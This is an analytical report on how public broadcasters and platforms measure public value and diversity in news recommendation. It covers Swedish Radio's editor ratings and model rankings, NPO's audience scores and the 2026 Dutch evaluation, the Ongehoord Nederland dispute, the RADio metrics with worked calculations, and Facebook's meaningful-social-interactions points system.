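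For the trial, Mel and Noir chose 30 articles at random and used English translations that people had checked. They recruited 30 editors, 27 of whom took part. The editors completed 68.9% of the ratings. Mel and Noir also mention more than 4,000 ratings, but 30 editors scoring 30 articles on four values could have produced at most 3,600.

The reliability figures in the table estimate how well the editors' average score reflects real differences between articles, on a scale from 0 to 1. An average can be reliable even when individual editors often disagree. If R is the reliability of an average of k editors, the reliability of a single editor is

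R ÷ (k − (k − 1)R).

With 20 editors, for example, this gives about 0.45 for in-depth analysis and only 0.13 for forward looking. Some editors were also much stricter than others. One gave an average diversity score of 0.18 and another 3.2, although not everyone rated the same articles. SR may have a similar problem because it relies on a duty editor to judge each clip, though its criteria differ.

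Mel and Noir then compared the editors' five highest-ranked articles with the top five from each of eight models. Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo each found four of the editors' choices. (The study gives this as 75%, but four out of five is 80%.) Three models, including GPT-4o, found three, and the other three found two. Someone choosing five articles at random would match at least four about once in 1,100 attempts and at least two about 18% of the time, so the best results are very unlikely to be luck, though luck could easily explain the weakest.

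Six of the eight models also shared a mistake, putting Article 28 in their top five when the editors did not. Combining several models would not have corrected this, because most of them agreed. Using models from different companies therefore does not replace checking their rankings against people's.

Newer models may match editors more closely, but a test of 30 articles is still very small, since the exchange receives that many in about 22 minutes. Mel and Noir also expect editors to select stories that score above a threshold. Agreement on the top five is poor evidence of how many good articles would fall just below that threshold.

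The exchange also offers editors a label from another model, Constructive Institute's *Constructive News Algorithm*, which identifies stories that include solutions and nuance and support democratic conversation. Journalists scored more than 3,000 articles from 1 to 5, and the developers trained the model on 80% of them, counting a 4 or 5 as constructive. On the rest, it matched the journalists' labels 88% of the time, about as often as two journalists agreed with each other. How impressive this is depends on what share of the articles were constructive. If 80% were not, a model that labeled every article "not constructive" would be right 80% of the time.

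The institute also turns these labels into weekly reports on how constructive a newsroom's coverage has been. Constructive Institute's *Constructive News Mirror* lists SR as a user and says that editors show the reports to journalists. Journalists who see these scores regularly can learn what raises them, as SR's reporters did with the public service rating. In the Public Service Algorithm, a second named source or a quotation from a resident can earn a point, whether or not it improves the article.

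Editors' corrections will catch some of these cases, but editors are more likely to look at high-scoring articles than low-scoring ones. The broadcasters could regularly ask editors to score a random sample of articles from the whole exchange without seeing the model's scores. This would reveal weak articles tailored to meet the conditions and good ones that don't meet them.

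## The Dutch public broadcaster: audience ratings of public value and the 2026 evaluation

Dutch public broadcasting consists of thirteen broadcasters, which make the programmes, and an umbrella body, NPO (Nederlandse Publieke Omroep), which schedules them, divides the budget and runs the streaming service NPO Start. NPO asks viewers to rate the public value of what they watched, whereas Swedish Radio asks its editors to rate stories. Dutch law requires an independent committee to evaluate the whole system every five years. The latest evaluation, the Evaluatiecommissie's *Focus op de kernwaarden* (May 2026), covers the audience scores and the targets that NPO agrees with the government.

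### Asking viewers about public value

According to Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, NPO uses a mobile app to poll thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched. It turns the answers into a score, which it uses as a weight in its recommender.

Harbers, Willemsen and Rutten, in *Values in Public Service Media Recommenders*, give a closer account of an older version, from around 2019. They attended design meetings at NPO and interviewed the head of the development team. The algorithm then combined five factors:

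- novelty
- click-through rate
- personalization
- the fraction of a programme that people watched
- public value, based on users' ratings of programmes on eight values, one of which was pluralism.

If all five factors and all eight values counted equally, pluralism would make up 1/5 × 1/8 = 2.5% of a programme's score. Yet pluralism was the most prominent aim of NPO's project to redesign the recommender. The developers did not know how to turn it into code and did not think this was their job, while their colleagues struggled to define it in terms the developers could use. At the time, the algorithm produced only a small part of the recommendations, and only for the minority of visitors who had an account.

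The current public value score combines viewers' responses to several statements about, for example, whether a programme seemed reliable and independent, and whether it included different opinions and groups of people. NPO also asks about quality, impact and general appreciation, and sets a minimum for each score. In its review of 2023, NPO reported an average public value of 8.2 for television programmes and quoted comments from its Media Appreciatie Panel, an audience panel. NPO's *Kwartaalblik Publieke Omroep* (2025) also gives 8.2 and presents the scores as a good report card from the Dutch public.

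The Evaluatiecommissie lists the results by genre. These are the scores for 2024:

| Genre | Public value | Quality | Impact | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO's minimum | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Documentary | 8.3 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Knowledge and education | 8.3 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 8.1 |
| Religion and philosophy | 8.1 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Human interest | 8.1 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Journalism | 8.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
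| Culture | 7.8 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.0 |
| Drama | 7.8 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 8.1 |
| Entertainment | 7.8 | 8.5 | 6.6 | 7.9 |

Every genre met every minimum in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The order of the genres is plausible, with documentaries above entertainment, but their public value scores are so close that they may have little effect on a ranking. Suppose NPO converts public value and the fraction watched to a scale from 0 to 1 and weights them equally. Documentary then leads entertainment by 0.83 − 0.78 = 0.05. If viewers typically watch 6 percentage points more of an entertainment show than of a documentary, the entertainment show ranks higher. Individual programmes vary more than genres do, and NPO could stretch the scale to make differences count for more. Neither Harbers and colleagues nor Meese and Herbertson give the weight that NPO uses, so outsiders cannot work out how much the score changes the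 list.

### Who doesn't rate a programme

The Evaluatiecommissie objects that the score mainly reflects the views of people who like a programme, because NPO asks only those who watch it. Suppose 1,000 people try a new series, and half give it 8 and half give it 4. The average is 6.0, below NPO's minimum. If three-quarters of those who dislike the series stop watching, the remaining audience is 500 people who give it 8 and 125 who give it 4. The average rises to 7.2, which is above the minimum, although the series hasn't changed.

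*Ongehoord Nieuws* shows how much the choice of raters can matter. It is the current affairs programme of Ongehoord Nederland ("Unheard Netherlands"), a broadcaster for people who worry about globalisation, migration and climate policy. NPO has two public value scores for the programme, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Year | Recent viewers (minimum 70) | People who know the programme (minimum 40) |
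|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68.3 | 23 |
| 2023 | 80.2 | 34 |
| 2024 | 83.1 | – |

The two scores are not directly comparable. For the second, NPO shows people a list of public and commercial programmes and asks how important each programme they know is to Dutch society. But in 2023 *Ongehoord Nieuws* was 10 points above the minimum on one score and 6 points below it on the other.

NPO trusts the viewers' score most in a programme's first year, because people who dislike a programme stop watching. *Ongehoord Nieuws* narrowly missed the minimum score in its first year. Its score may have risen later because viewers who disliked it had left. But the broadcaster's weekly television audience stayed at about 680,000, and the score among people who knew the programme also rose, so viewers may have thought the programme was improving.

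A recommender can make this bias worse. It shows a programme mostly to people who are likely to enjoy it, their ratings raise its public value score, and the higher score leads to more recommendations. NPO could reduce the effect by paying a random sample of the population to watch and rate assigned episodes. Doing this for every programme would be too expensive, but doing it for a few dozen a year would show how far off the daily scores are.

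Even a perfect sample of viewers could not judge everything the score covers. The committee points out that viewers do not see how a programme is made, so they can hardly tell whether its makers were independent or checked their facts.

### The civic ground truth proposal

Meese and Herbertson, of RMIT University in Melbourne, want to build on NPO's method by asking a representative sample of the public about news that people have not necessarily chosen to read. They call the resulting judgements "civic ground truth". Their plan has five steps:

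1. They collect every article that news.com.au, one of Australia's most visited commercial news sites, publishes in a month. For each one they record the headline, main image, author and date.
2. Software measures how often people look up the names in the headline on Wikipedia, how emotional and surprising its wording is, and how closely it resembles clickbait.
3. They group similar articles and draw a sample from every group.
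4. A nationally representative panel reads a short description of the public interest. Each member then rates a random selection of the articles for personal interest, public interest and particular aspects of public value.
5. A model learns how the ratings relate to the measures from the second step and to the raters' backgrounds. It then predicts scores for other articles, which a recommender can use in re-ranking.

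When Meese and Herbertson presented this plan in September 2025, the questionnaire was almost ready but the survey had not taken place. The paper therefore does not report whether the predicted scores match what people think.

The plan addresses the problem of who rates, but its raters may know less about what they rate. The dataset contains headlines but not full articles, so they would probably judge an article largely by its headline. NPO's second score has a similar weakness, since some of the people who give it no longer watch the programme.

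The predictions will probably also miss much of what makes news valuable. Suppose two headlines name the prime minister in equally neutral words, but one announces a new pension law and the other a holiday. The measures from the second step would be almost identical, so the model would give both articles about the same public value. Meese and Herbertson plan to set aside some of the rated articles for testing, which would show how often this happens.

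An average over the whole population is hard to interpret for a programme meant for a minority, such as *Ongehoord Nieuws*, because a low score from everyone else does not prove that it lacks public value. Meese and Herbertson propose separate scores for groups with different civic outlooks, so that the majority does not override the rest. But as the groups get narrower, the method comes closer to NPO's original problem, in which a programme's supporters decide how valuable it is.

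### Targets met and values left out

Dutch media law sets four core values for public broadcasting: quality and reliability, pluralism, independence, and accessibility. The Evaluatiecommissie examined whether NPO had met its targets for 2022 to 2024 and what the results showed about these values. NPO met most of its targets, often by a wide margin.

| Target | Required | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
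| Television airtime for journalism, culture, education and human interest | 50% | 78% |
| Programme budget spent on independent productions | 25% | 37% |
| Recordings of performing arts | 30 | 46 |
| Dutch films shown | 18 | 161 |
| Television programmes with subtitles | 95% | 99% |
| Population that the television channels reach each week | 60% | 72% |
| Women in key roles in news and current affairs | 46% | 39.3% |

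NPO showed 161 films against a target of 18, so the target had no influence on it. The main exception to NPO's success was the diversity of people in key roles, such as presenters and experts, where it missed most of its targets in both 2023 and 2024. It nevertheless marked this goal as achieved in its own review of 2023.

NPO met some other targets only on paper. It reserved the required €3.5 million a year for Dutch feature films in 2022 and 2023, but spent only €2.4 million and €2.0 million. It also had to show that entertainment led viewers to other kinds of programme. NPO counted people who watched entertainment and another genre in the same week, but the committee rejected this measure because it does not show that one led to the other. The committee suggested counting people who keep watching when the next programme starts. That would be a better measure, but some of them would have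 watched the next programme anyway. NPO could test for the effect by randomly varying what NPO Start offers after an entertainment show.

For journalism, NPO counted how often its investigations led to questions in parliament. The number rose from 240 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2024. This is good evidence that politicians pay attention to the programmes, but an inaccurate report can also prompt a question.

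The performance agreements between NPO and the minister covered the core values unevenly and did not mention independence. On quality and reliability, they required only that NPO report its audience ratings. They set many targets for pluralism, but these covered things such as regional news bulletins and the budget for religious programmes. The law sets the harder requirement that programmes reflect the convictions, opinions and interests of the population. Under the law, broadcasters should also represent different "currents" in society, but the authorities have never managed to define a current. Some broadcasters represent a religion, others a political movement, a generation or a "mentality".

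Accessibility had the clearest measures, including subtitles, sign language and reach by age group. In 2024 NPO reached 66% of people aged 13 to 34 each week and 95% of those aged 65 and over. But the committee understands accessibility as reaching every group in society, not just every age group. In 2019 the previous evaluation, the Evaluatiecommissie Nederlandse Publieke Omroep's *Samen voor het publiek belang*, found that NPO knew too little about its reach among Dutch people with a migration background.

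The 2019 committee also warned that the focus on detail in NPO's reporting could obscure whether it was fulfilling its remit. The 2026 committee could not tell from NPO's extensive yearly reports how well NPO was doing on the four values, so more data of the same kind would not help. It recommends shorter reports, with indicators closer to the values, and assessments by experts or other journalists using clear criteria. It also wants broadcasters to publish their safeguards, corrections and incidents. NOS, the news broadcaster, already has four levels of editors and checks its own output daily. Outsiders could verify that such safeguards exist, but would have to examine programmes to find out whether the safeguards work.

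One current attempt at better criteria is a framework that the firm Sjoege created with NPO, which its developers describe in the article *The Public Method*. The framework asks editors to define what a title does for individuals, such as helping them understand the news, and for society, such as uncovering information. Each title can then have its own standard, so an investigative programme need not compete with a news bulletin on reach.

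The evaluation has limits as an audit. NPO's supervisory board appointed the committee and set its benchmarks in consultation with the minister. The committee took most of its figures from NPO's own reviews, so it could not measure values that NPO had not measured. It still found targets that NPO had wrongly marked as achieved when it compared NPO's conclusions with the underlying figures.

### Ongehoord Nederland and the journalism code

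All the broadcasters have signed a journalism code, which is the most concrete definition of quality in the system, but the Evaluatiecommissie found that no one can properly enforce it.

| Body | Can it judge content? | What can it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman | Yes, against the code | Publish its findings |
| Media Authority | It is very reluctant to, and mainly checks internal procedures | Fine a broadcaster up to €225,000 per violation of media law |
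| NPO | It has no clear power to enforce the code | Withhold part of a broadcaster's budget if it defies binding decisions or does not cooperate enough |
| Minister | No, to protect editorial independence | Withdraw a broadcaster's licence in certain cases |
| Courts | Only in exceptional cases, such as incitement to hatred or violence | Apply the law |

The dispute over Ongehoord Nederland exposed this gap. In June 2022 the ombudsman reported on 29 editions of *Ongehoord Nieuws* and found that presenters had let demonstrably false information go unchallenged. A second report in November, on 23 editions, found the same problem and also found that presenters sometimes made false statements themselves.

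NPO imposed three sanctions on the broadcaster in 2022 and 2023. It could not punish violations of the code directly, so it argued that ignoring journalistic standards was a failure to cooperate. After the first sanction, it also asked the Media Authority to act. The authority refused, partly because it thought NPO should deal with the matter first. In April 2023 NPO asked the state secretary for media to withdraw the broadcaster's provisional licence. She declined in December because the law did not let her take the code into account and the other evidence of poor cooperation was not serious enough. She added that supervising journalistic quality was the Media Authority's job.

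NPO then withdrew two of the three sanctions to give the broadcaster room to improve. Ongehoord Nederland took this as proof that it had not violated the code. The committee disagrees because the state secretary had not ruled on the ombudsman's findings. Between 2023 and 2026, the ombudsman published nine more findings of violations in the programme.

Ongehoord Nederland replies that the ombudsman's conclusions rest on a one-sided view of the truth. It argues that giving airtime to people who doubt that humans cause climate change is not the same as spreading false information. It also says it has tightened its editorial policy, trained its staff, appointed a fact-checker and opened a corrections page. The committee concluded that the documents the broadcaster submitted against the ombudsman's findings did not undermine those findings, and that the new procedures had not improved the programme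 enough.

The committee did credit Ongehoord Nederland with making public broadcasting more pluralistic. It is less clear how many people the broadcaster connects to the public system. Only 1,000 to 3,000 of its weekly television viewers, less than 0.5%, watched no other public broadcaster. That figure excludes online viewing and doesn't measure how many of the other viewers came to public television because of Ongehoord Nederland.

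In September 2025 the Media Authority fined the broadcaster over two conflicts of interest. In one case, a director was responsible for staff matters involving a relative. In the other, the authority found that a staff member's political interests had become mixed with editorial decisions. The broadcaster has appealed. Under the current rules, the authority was therefore more willing to act on a conflict of interest than on false information in a programme.

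### A regulator with power over content

The Evaluatiecommissie proposes an independent regulator that could judge the content of programmes and impose sanctions, from warnings to removing a broadcaster from the public system, a power it would take over from the minister. Broadcasters would have to publish corrections and explain how they had responded to the regulator's rulings. In a joint response, NPO and all the broadcasters except Ongehoord Nederland said they recognised the committee's findings and took its recommendations very seriously.

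Ongehoord Nederland's complaint about a one-sided view of the truth would carry more weight against a regulator that could remove the broadcaster. The complaint is weakest where the ombudsman found specific errors, since anyone with a recording can check whether a guest made a false claim and whether the presenter challenged it. It is stronger on the choice of subjects and guests. The ombudsman accepts that broadcasters may have a political leaning as long as they work independently and do justice to the facts, and a regulator would need to write that distinction into its rules.

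A regulator would also have to show that it treated broadcasters equally. The ombudsman noted in 2022 that some of the same faults occurred at other broadcasters, though less often. If the regulator examined 52 editions of one programme but waited for complaints about other programmes, it would find most violations in that one. Random samples from every broadcaster would avoid the selection problems that weakened the American and British audits of political balance.

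The most serious risk is that a government could gain control of the regulator and use it to silence critics. In 2023 the state secretary could not remove Ongehoord Nederland over its journalism, even though NPO had asked for its removal. The same gap in oversight would also protect a broadcaster whose accurate reporting angered the government, and the proposal would close it. The risk is realistic, because the committee itself describes growing political hostility to NPO, including one party's wish to abolish it. The committee insists that the regulator's political independence must be guaranteed, which would depend largely on who appoints its members, who pays for it and whether broadcasters can appeal to a court.

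The committee also wants broadcasters to stop publicly questioning the regulator's authority, even when they disagree with a ruling. It is referring to attacks such as Ongehoord Nederland's claim that the ombudsman was running a political smear campaign. Broadcasters could still contest rulings through set procedures, but a ban on public criticism would make it harder for the public to find out if the regulator was biased. It would also prevent journalists from criticizing a body with power over their work.

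Planned reforms to the whole system may settle Ongehoord Nederland's future first. The government wants to merge the broadcasters from 2029 into four or five "broadcasting houses" with permanent places, which would end the minister's role in granting licences. Ongehoord Nederland says that other broadcasters have been reluctant to share a house with it or have refused. If none accepts it, Ongehoord Nederland could lose its place without any regulator ruling on its journalism.

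## Measuring whether a news feed serves democracy

Dutch law requires public broadcasting to reflect the convictions and opinions of the whole population, but NPO never set a target that measured whether it did. Researchers in Amsterdam have proposed a framework, RADio, that could measure this for a news feed. Unlike ARD's diversity score, RADio assesses normative diversity, which is variety judged against what democracy needs.

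### Four theories of democracy

Natali Helberger, an information law scholar, argued that different theories of democracy imply different roles for the news. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *Recommenders with a mission* to describe four kinds of recommender.

In the liberal theory, citizens know best what they need, so the feed should follow each reader's interests, even if some people mostly choose celebrity news and cat videos. In the participatory theory, citizens should play an active part in their community, so readers should learn about the same important topics, in a form they can understand, and see opinions in proportion to how common they are.

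The deliberative theory emphasises reasoned debate, so a feed based on it gives opposing views equal space and favours an impartial tone. According to the critical theory, calm debate can hide inequality. A critical feed highlights people whom the mainstream media overlook and allows anger and provocation, but not hate speech.

No feed can satisfy all four theories. If readers specialize in their own interests, for example, they will not all see the same topics. The researchers don't rank the theories, and they leave the choice to each media organisation. An organisation that doesn't choose will usually end up closest to the liberal theory, because most existing recommenders follow readers' preferences.

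### Five measures

The 2020 paper also proposed five measures:

- **Calibration** is how closely recommendations match what a reader has read before, in topic or in difficulty.
- **Fragmentation** is how far different readers see different news stories.
- **Activation** is how emotional the recommended articles are, compared with all the articles available.
- **Representation** is how the mix of viewpoints in the recommendations compares with a target mix.
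- **Alternative voices** is how the share of people from minority groups compares with their share in the available articles.

Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, gave all five a common formula, which produces a score from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the two things compared have the same mix. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024), in a longer version of the paper, list what each theory would want:

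| Measure | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (difficulty) | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

A low calibration score means the recommendations closely match the reader's history, so under the liberal theory the score should be low. "Inverse" means the rarest viewpoints get the most space.

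### Comparing two distributions

To use the formula, an organisation chooses a feature of the articles, such as which party they mention, and works out how common each value of that feature is in a reader's list. Articles near the top count for more because readers are more likely to see them. The article at position i has a weight of 1/i, so

Q(x) = total weight of articles with value x ÷ total weight of all articles.

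P(x) is the share of the same value in whatever the organisation compares the list with, such as all available articles. The score is the square root of a standard statistic, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x)/M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x)/M(x)] )

Here M(x) is the average of P(x) and Q(x), and Σ means the sum over all values of x. The score is 1 when the two distributions do not overlap.

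Suppose a news site's articles mention only two parties, and 75% of the mentions are of the governing party. A reader's list has two articles about the opposition at the top, followed by three about the governing party. The weights are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 2.28. The opposition's share is 1.5 ÷ 2.28 = 66%, and the governing party's is 34%. M is therefore about 55% for the governing party and 45% for the opposition, and

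D = √(½ × 0.128 + ½ × 0.121) = √0.124 = 0.35.

If the site moves the two opposition articles to the bottom, the governing party's share rises to 80% and the score falls to 0.05. Without the weights, both lists would get the same score.

### Choosing the target

Whether 0.05 is better than 0.35 depends on the target. The next table shows scores for three orderings of the same five articles against three targets for the governing party's share. G is an article about the governing party and O is one about the opposition.

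| Order | Governing party's weighted share | Target 75% (in proportion) | Target 50% (equal) | Target 25% (inverse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G G G O O | 80% | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| O G G G O | 47% | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| O O G G G | 34% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

Each order comes closest to a different target. The formula measures the distance to a target, but choosing the target is a political decision. A target of equal space for every party looks fair with two parties, but with fifteen it would give a party with 1% of the vote as much space as one with 30%.

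A target based on the site's own articles can also hide the newsroom's bias. If its journalists write almost entirely about one party, a feed that does the same will score close to 0. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest using an outside target, such as other organisations' coverage or official political statistics. This would make the bias easier to notice, but someone would still have to choose between, for instance, seats in parliament and votes at the last election.

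The formula also does not account for how close parties are politically. Replacing a left-wing party with a similar one can change the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party.

The measures that should be high under the critical theory also fail to show in which direction a list differs from the available articles. For example, if people from minority groups make up 20% of those mentioned in the available articles, a list that leaves them out scores 0.33 for alternative voices, and so does a list in which they make up 57%. The 2020 version of activation avoided this problem by giving a negative score to feeds that were more neutral than the available articles. An organisation could also avoid it by setting a specific target, such as 40%, and aiming for a low score against that target, or by publishing the shares themselves.

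### A trial on MSN News

The researchers tried the measures on MIND, a public Microsoft dataset that covers a million users of MSN News over six weeks in 2019. They compared the recommendations of four neural networks, each trained to predict clicks, with a list of the most popular articles and a random selection.

The four networks had similar scores. On representation, they ranged from 0.12 to 0.14, while the random selection scored 0.26. The random selection scored highest on all five measures, much as random picks did best on ARD's public value metrics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject the conclusion that an organisation should choose random selection because it scores highest.

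The random recommender's result for representation is also strange, because a random selection should, on average, resemble the supply it comes from. Its list differed from the supply more than any other. Any short list will differ somewhat by chance, but this applies to every recommender in the trial.

The labels behind the scores were also crude. For activation, the researchers used software that rates how positive or negative a text is. For representation, they counted mentions of politicians and parties. For alternative voices, they counted a person as a minority voice if the software could not match the name to a Wikipedia page. This rule sorts people by prominence, so a famous politician from an ethnic minority counts as a majority voice. The researchers call it "largely oversimplified". The trial shows that the calculations can run on a large dataset, but little about how well MSN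 News served democracy.

Small design decisions also changed the results. For the same recommendations, calibration averaged about 0.6 when the researchers sorted articles into broad categories, such as sport, and about 0.8 when they used finer ones, such as American football. As with ZDF's audience goals, an auditor would need to know that the categories were chosen before anyone saw the results.

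The researchers designed RADio to evaluate recommenders and have not yet turned it into an objective that a system can maximize directly. This is difficult partly because RADio scores a whole list, while most recommenders score articles one at a time. *D-RDW* (2025) presents an algorithm that selects articles to meet a chosen distribution, for example of party mentions. On data from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet*, the algorithm achieved the best result on almost all the RADio measures. But for representation, the developers counted a large distance from the supply as success because the supply mentioned parties unequally. The same result would be a failure under the participatory theory.

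### Whether everyone meets a category

Most of these measures assess one reader's list at a time, while fragmentation compares readers in pairs. A public broadcaster may also want to know whether its whole audience encounters a particular kind of work, such as films by women. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of this, called commonality, based partly on the principle of universality.

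The measure estimates how familiar the recommendations will make each user with the category, on a scale from 0 to 1, then multiplies the estimates for all users together. If a service has two users with familiarity 0.9 and 0.1, commonality is 0.09. If both are at 0.5, it is 0.25, although the average is the same. A recommender therefore can't make up for neglecting one user by showing another even more films by women.

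This makes commonality a good match for universality, and a useful check on recommenders that show minority culture only to people who already like it. However, the score falls to zero if even one user sees nothing from the category, and the product becomes very small with a large audience, so comparisons need a logarithm or a similar adjustment. Someone also has to choose the categories that everyone should encounter, just as RADio needs a target.

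### Experiments on readers

A feed could meet its target without changing its readers. In *It ain't easy*, Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024) tested whether activation and alternative voices have the effects the theories predict. In their preregistered experiment, 715 people saw news with a low or high level of activating language, combined with a low, medium or high level of alternative voices. They then measured support for policies, tolerance of outcomes, tolerance of other groups, and political participation.

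*It ain't easy* reports that the diversification had "at best very small effects" on these outcomes once the analysis accounted for people's backgrounds and attitudes. Extreme diversification may also have made readers less satisfied.

The experiment tested a single exposure and was too small to rule out modest effects. By the standard formula, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between the two levels of activating language, and about 0.26 between two levels of alternative voices. Changes to social media ranking typically have smaller effects, which the experiment would probably have missed.

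*Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (2022), an earlier study by Lucien Heitz and colleagues, reported more encouraging results from an experiment with a news app the researchers had built. Users found diverse recommendations about as useful as those based on their preferences. Diverse recommendations were also associated with greater tolerance for opposing views, especially among conservatives, and may have nudged users towards preferring news that challenged their own views.

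The two studies used different methods, so they do not directly contradict each other. An app can also deliver diverse news repeatedly, which might have more effect than a single exposure. Still, the studies leave the case for RADio incomplete. An organisation can reasonably choose a fair mix of viewpoints because it owes this to the people whose views it reports, whatever the effect on readers. But if it claims the mix makes readers more tolerant or more active, it needs better evidence than these experiments provide.

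### Three organisations, several meanings

Another objection is that organisations disagree about what diversity means. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed 12 people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library. They gave each person 15 items from their organisation's field and asked them to choose a diverse set of five.

The news organisation treated diversity mainly as a matter for journalists, who should include several perspectives when they choose and write stories. Its recommender was meant to help readers find important news they had missed. The broadcaster wanted viewers to recognise themselves in its programmes but also to encounter people unlike them. Staff acknowledged that colleagues confused giving people different recommendations with showing them different perspectives on a topic. The library wanted more people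 to read, and wanted to correct for the many books by white American men in its collection.

All but one of the interviewees mentioned a balance of topics or categories. Ordinary measures already capture this kind of diversity, so an industry standard based on points of agreement would leave out most of what RADio adds. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common each view is, but they do show that one definition would not suit even three public organisations in one country.

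*RADio-* (Vrijenhoek, 2024) lets each organisation build its own measures. It provides simplified code in which users choose the feature, the distribution to compare it with and whether the score should be low or high. As a result, two organisations' scores may no longer be comparable. An auditor could check whether each organisation met its own standard, but a body such as Germany's Media Council, which needs metrics that work across broadcasters, would still have to impose some common definitions.

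Building a measure is also difficult within a single newsroom. Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, ran four two-hour workshops with editors, developers and business staff at *Ekstra Bladet*. The group decided to measure newsworthiness by the share of hard news, but rejected the idea after seeing the results, because whether a topic was newsworthy depended on the moment. Drones, for example, had been a niche subject until people spotted Russian drones over Copenhagen. An up-to-date list of important topics would have helped, but the staff said nobody at the paper would maintain one.

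Participants usually read the charts of RADio-style scores correctly but doubted their ability to do so. One said, "I think I'm not clever enough to interpret this." An editor wanted to know what they could change if a score was poor. Some participants also said that readers' exposure to politicians was not their responsibility, although an earlier study of the newspaper's recommender had measured that exposure. Vrijenhoek concludes that a recommender can reflect a newsroom's values without benefiting society. This gives public service broadcasters a reason to involve people outside the newsroom in choosing the measures.

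### Missing data

Researchers who want to build such recommenders also lack suitable data. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025) found 171 technical papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a news recommender. Of these, 98 used the MIND dataset and 31 used the next most popular public dataset, from the Norwegian newspaper *Adresseavisen*.

These datasets record what people clicked, so they are suitable for predicting clicks. They do not label the viewpoints in each article, and labelling them by hand would be slow and expensive. Vrijenhoek adds that the four most used datasets all come from commercial outlets and none covers the weeks around a national election, when a balanced mix of political news matters most. A single new dataset would not be enough, because parties and social groups differ between countries and change over time. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek therefore want European law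 to give researchers continuing access to data. Such access would need safeguards for readers, since a record of what members of a minority read could harm them.

*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in building POPROX, a research platform that has sent subscribers personalized newsletters of Associated Press articles since January 2025. The team had hoped to use the agency's detailed labels, but these did not match the labels in public datasets. It settled for NRMS, one of the four networks in the RADio trial, and trained it on MIND. NRMS reads only headlines.

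POPROX also asks subscribers how interested they are in 14 topics. The team found no research on news recommenders that used such answers, so it had to invent its own method. Published techniques for improving fairness and diversity were hard to combine, because many re-rank the same list for conflicting purposes. The team still judges the results largely by reading the recommendations itself, which it calls "taste-testing". Higley and colleagues describe only one small service, but it now has a group of subscribers who have agreed to take part in research, and most academics have no such group. Experiments on these subscribers could last for months, whereas Mattis and colleagues tested a single exposure.

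### Media frames as labels

Software can supply some of the missing labels. Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025), in *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, use frames, the angles from which articles approach a subject. A report on immigration may treat it as a question of economics, security or morality, for example. A language model assigns each article one of 15 frames, and the recommender calculates

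score = similarity in content + λ × similarity in frame,

where both similarities compare the article with what the reader has clicked before. If λ is negative, the recommender favours unfamiliar frames. Suppose two articles have content scores of 1.2 and 1.0 and frame scores of 0.8 and −0.6. With λ at 0, the first ranks higher. With λ at −0.5, the second wins by 1.3 to 0.8.

In tests on Portuguese and Danish news, a method that uses frames (the ways articles present an issue) increased readers' exposure to frames they had not clicked before by up to 50%. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies frames earlier in the recommendation process, when selecting candidate articles.

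Using a model to label each article's frame is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can label enough articles by hand, but articles with the same frame can take opposing views. For example, an article arguing that immigration raises wages and one arguing that it lowers them both have an economic frame. The labels are also often wrong. The model chose the right frame for 67% of articles in its original test and 53% of 300 Portuguese articles, and it was particularly weak on frames such as morality and fairness.

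Labeling errors matter more when the same labels guide both the recommender and its evaluation. If the model mislabels an economic article as a moral one, the recommender may show it to add variety, and the evaluation will then count it as variety. Blind checks by human coders could detect such errors.

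## Social media feeds ranked for goals other than engagement

A newspaper such as *Ekstra Bladet* recommends articles by its own journalists, and the BBC's recommenders rank items from a closed catalogue. On an open platform, anyone can publish and people adapt their posts to the ranking, so a new ranking goal changes what they write as well as what users see. Facebook saw this happen after it reorganised its News Feed in January 2018 around what it called meaningful social interactions (MSI).

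### Facebook's two aims

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the change would strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. The feed would encourage people to interact with friends and family instead of passively watching professional content, which he said was worse for them. He expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. A feed with more conversation between friends could have made people feel better and also reversed the decline, but these two aims need different tests. A company can count comments automatically, but it has to ask people whether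 they feel better. Facebook chose a points system that counted interactions.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare, or confirming attendance at an event | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points by factors that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before this adjustment, a holiday photo with 150 likes and two significant comments would score 150 + 60 = 210 points. A post insulting many local residents, with 10 likes, 10 angry reactions and 15 significant comments, would score 10 + 50 + 450 = 510 points, even if every comment objected to it.

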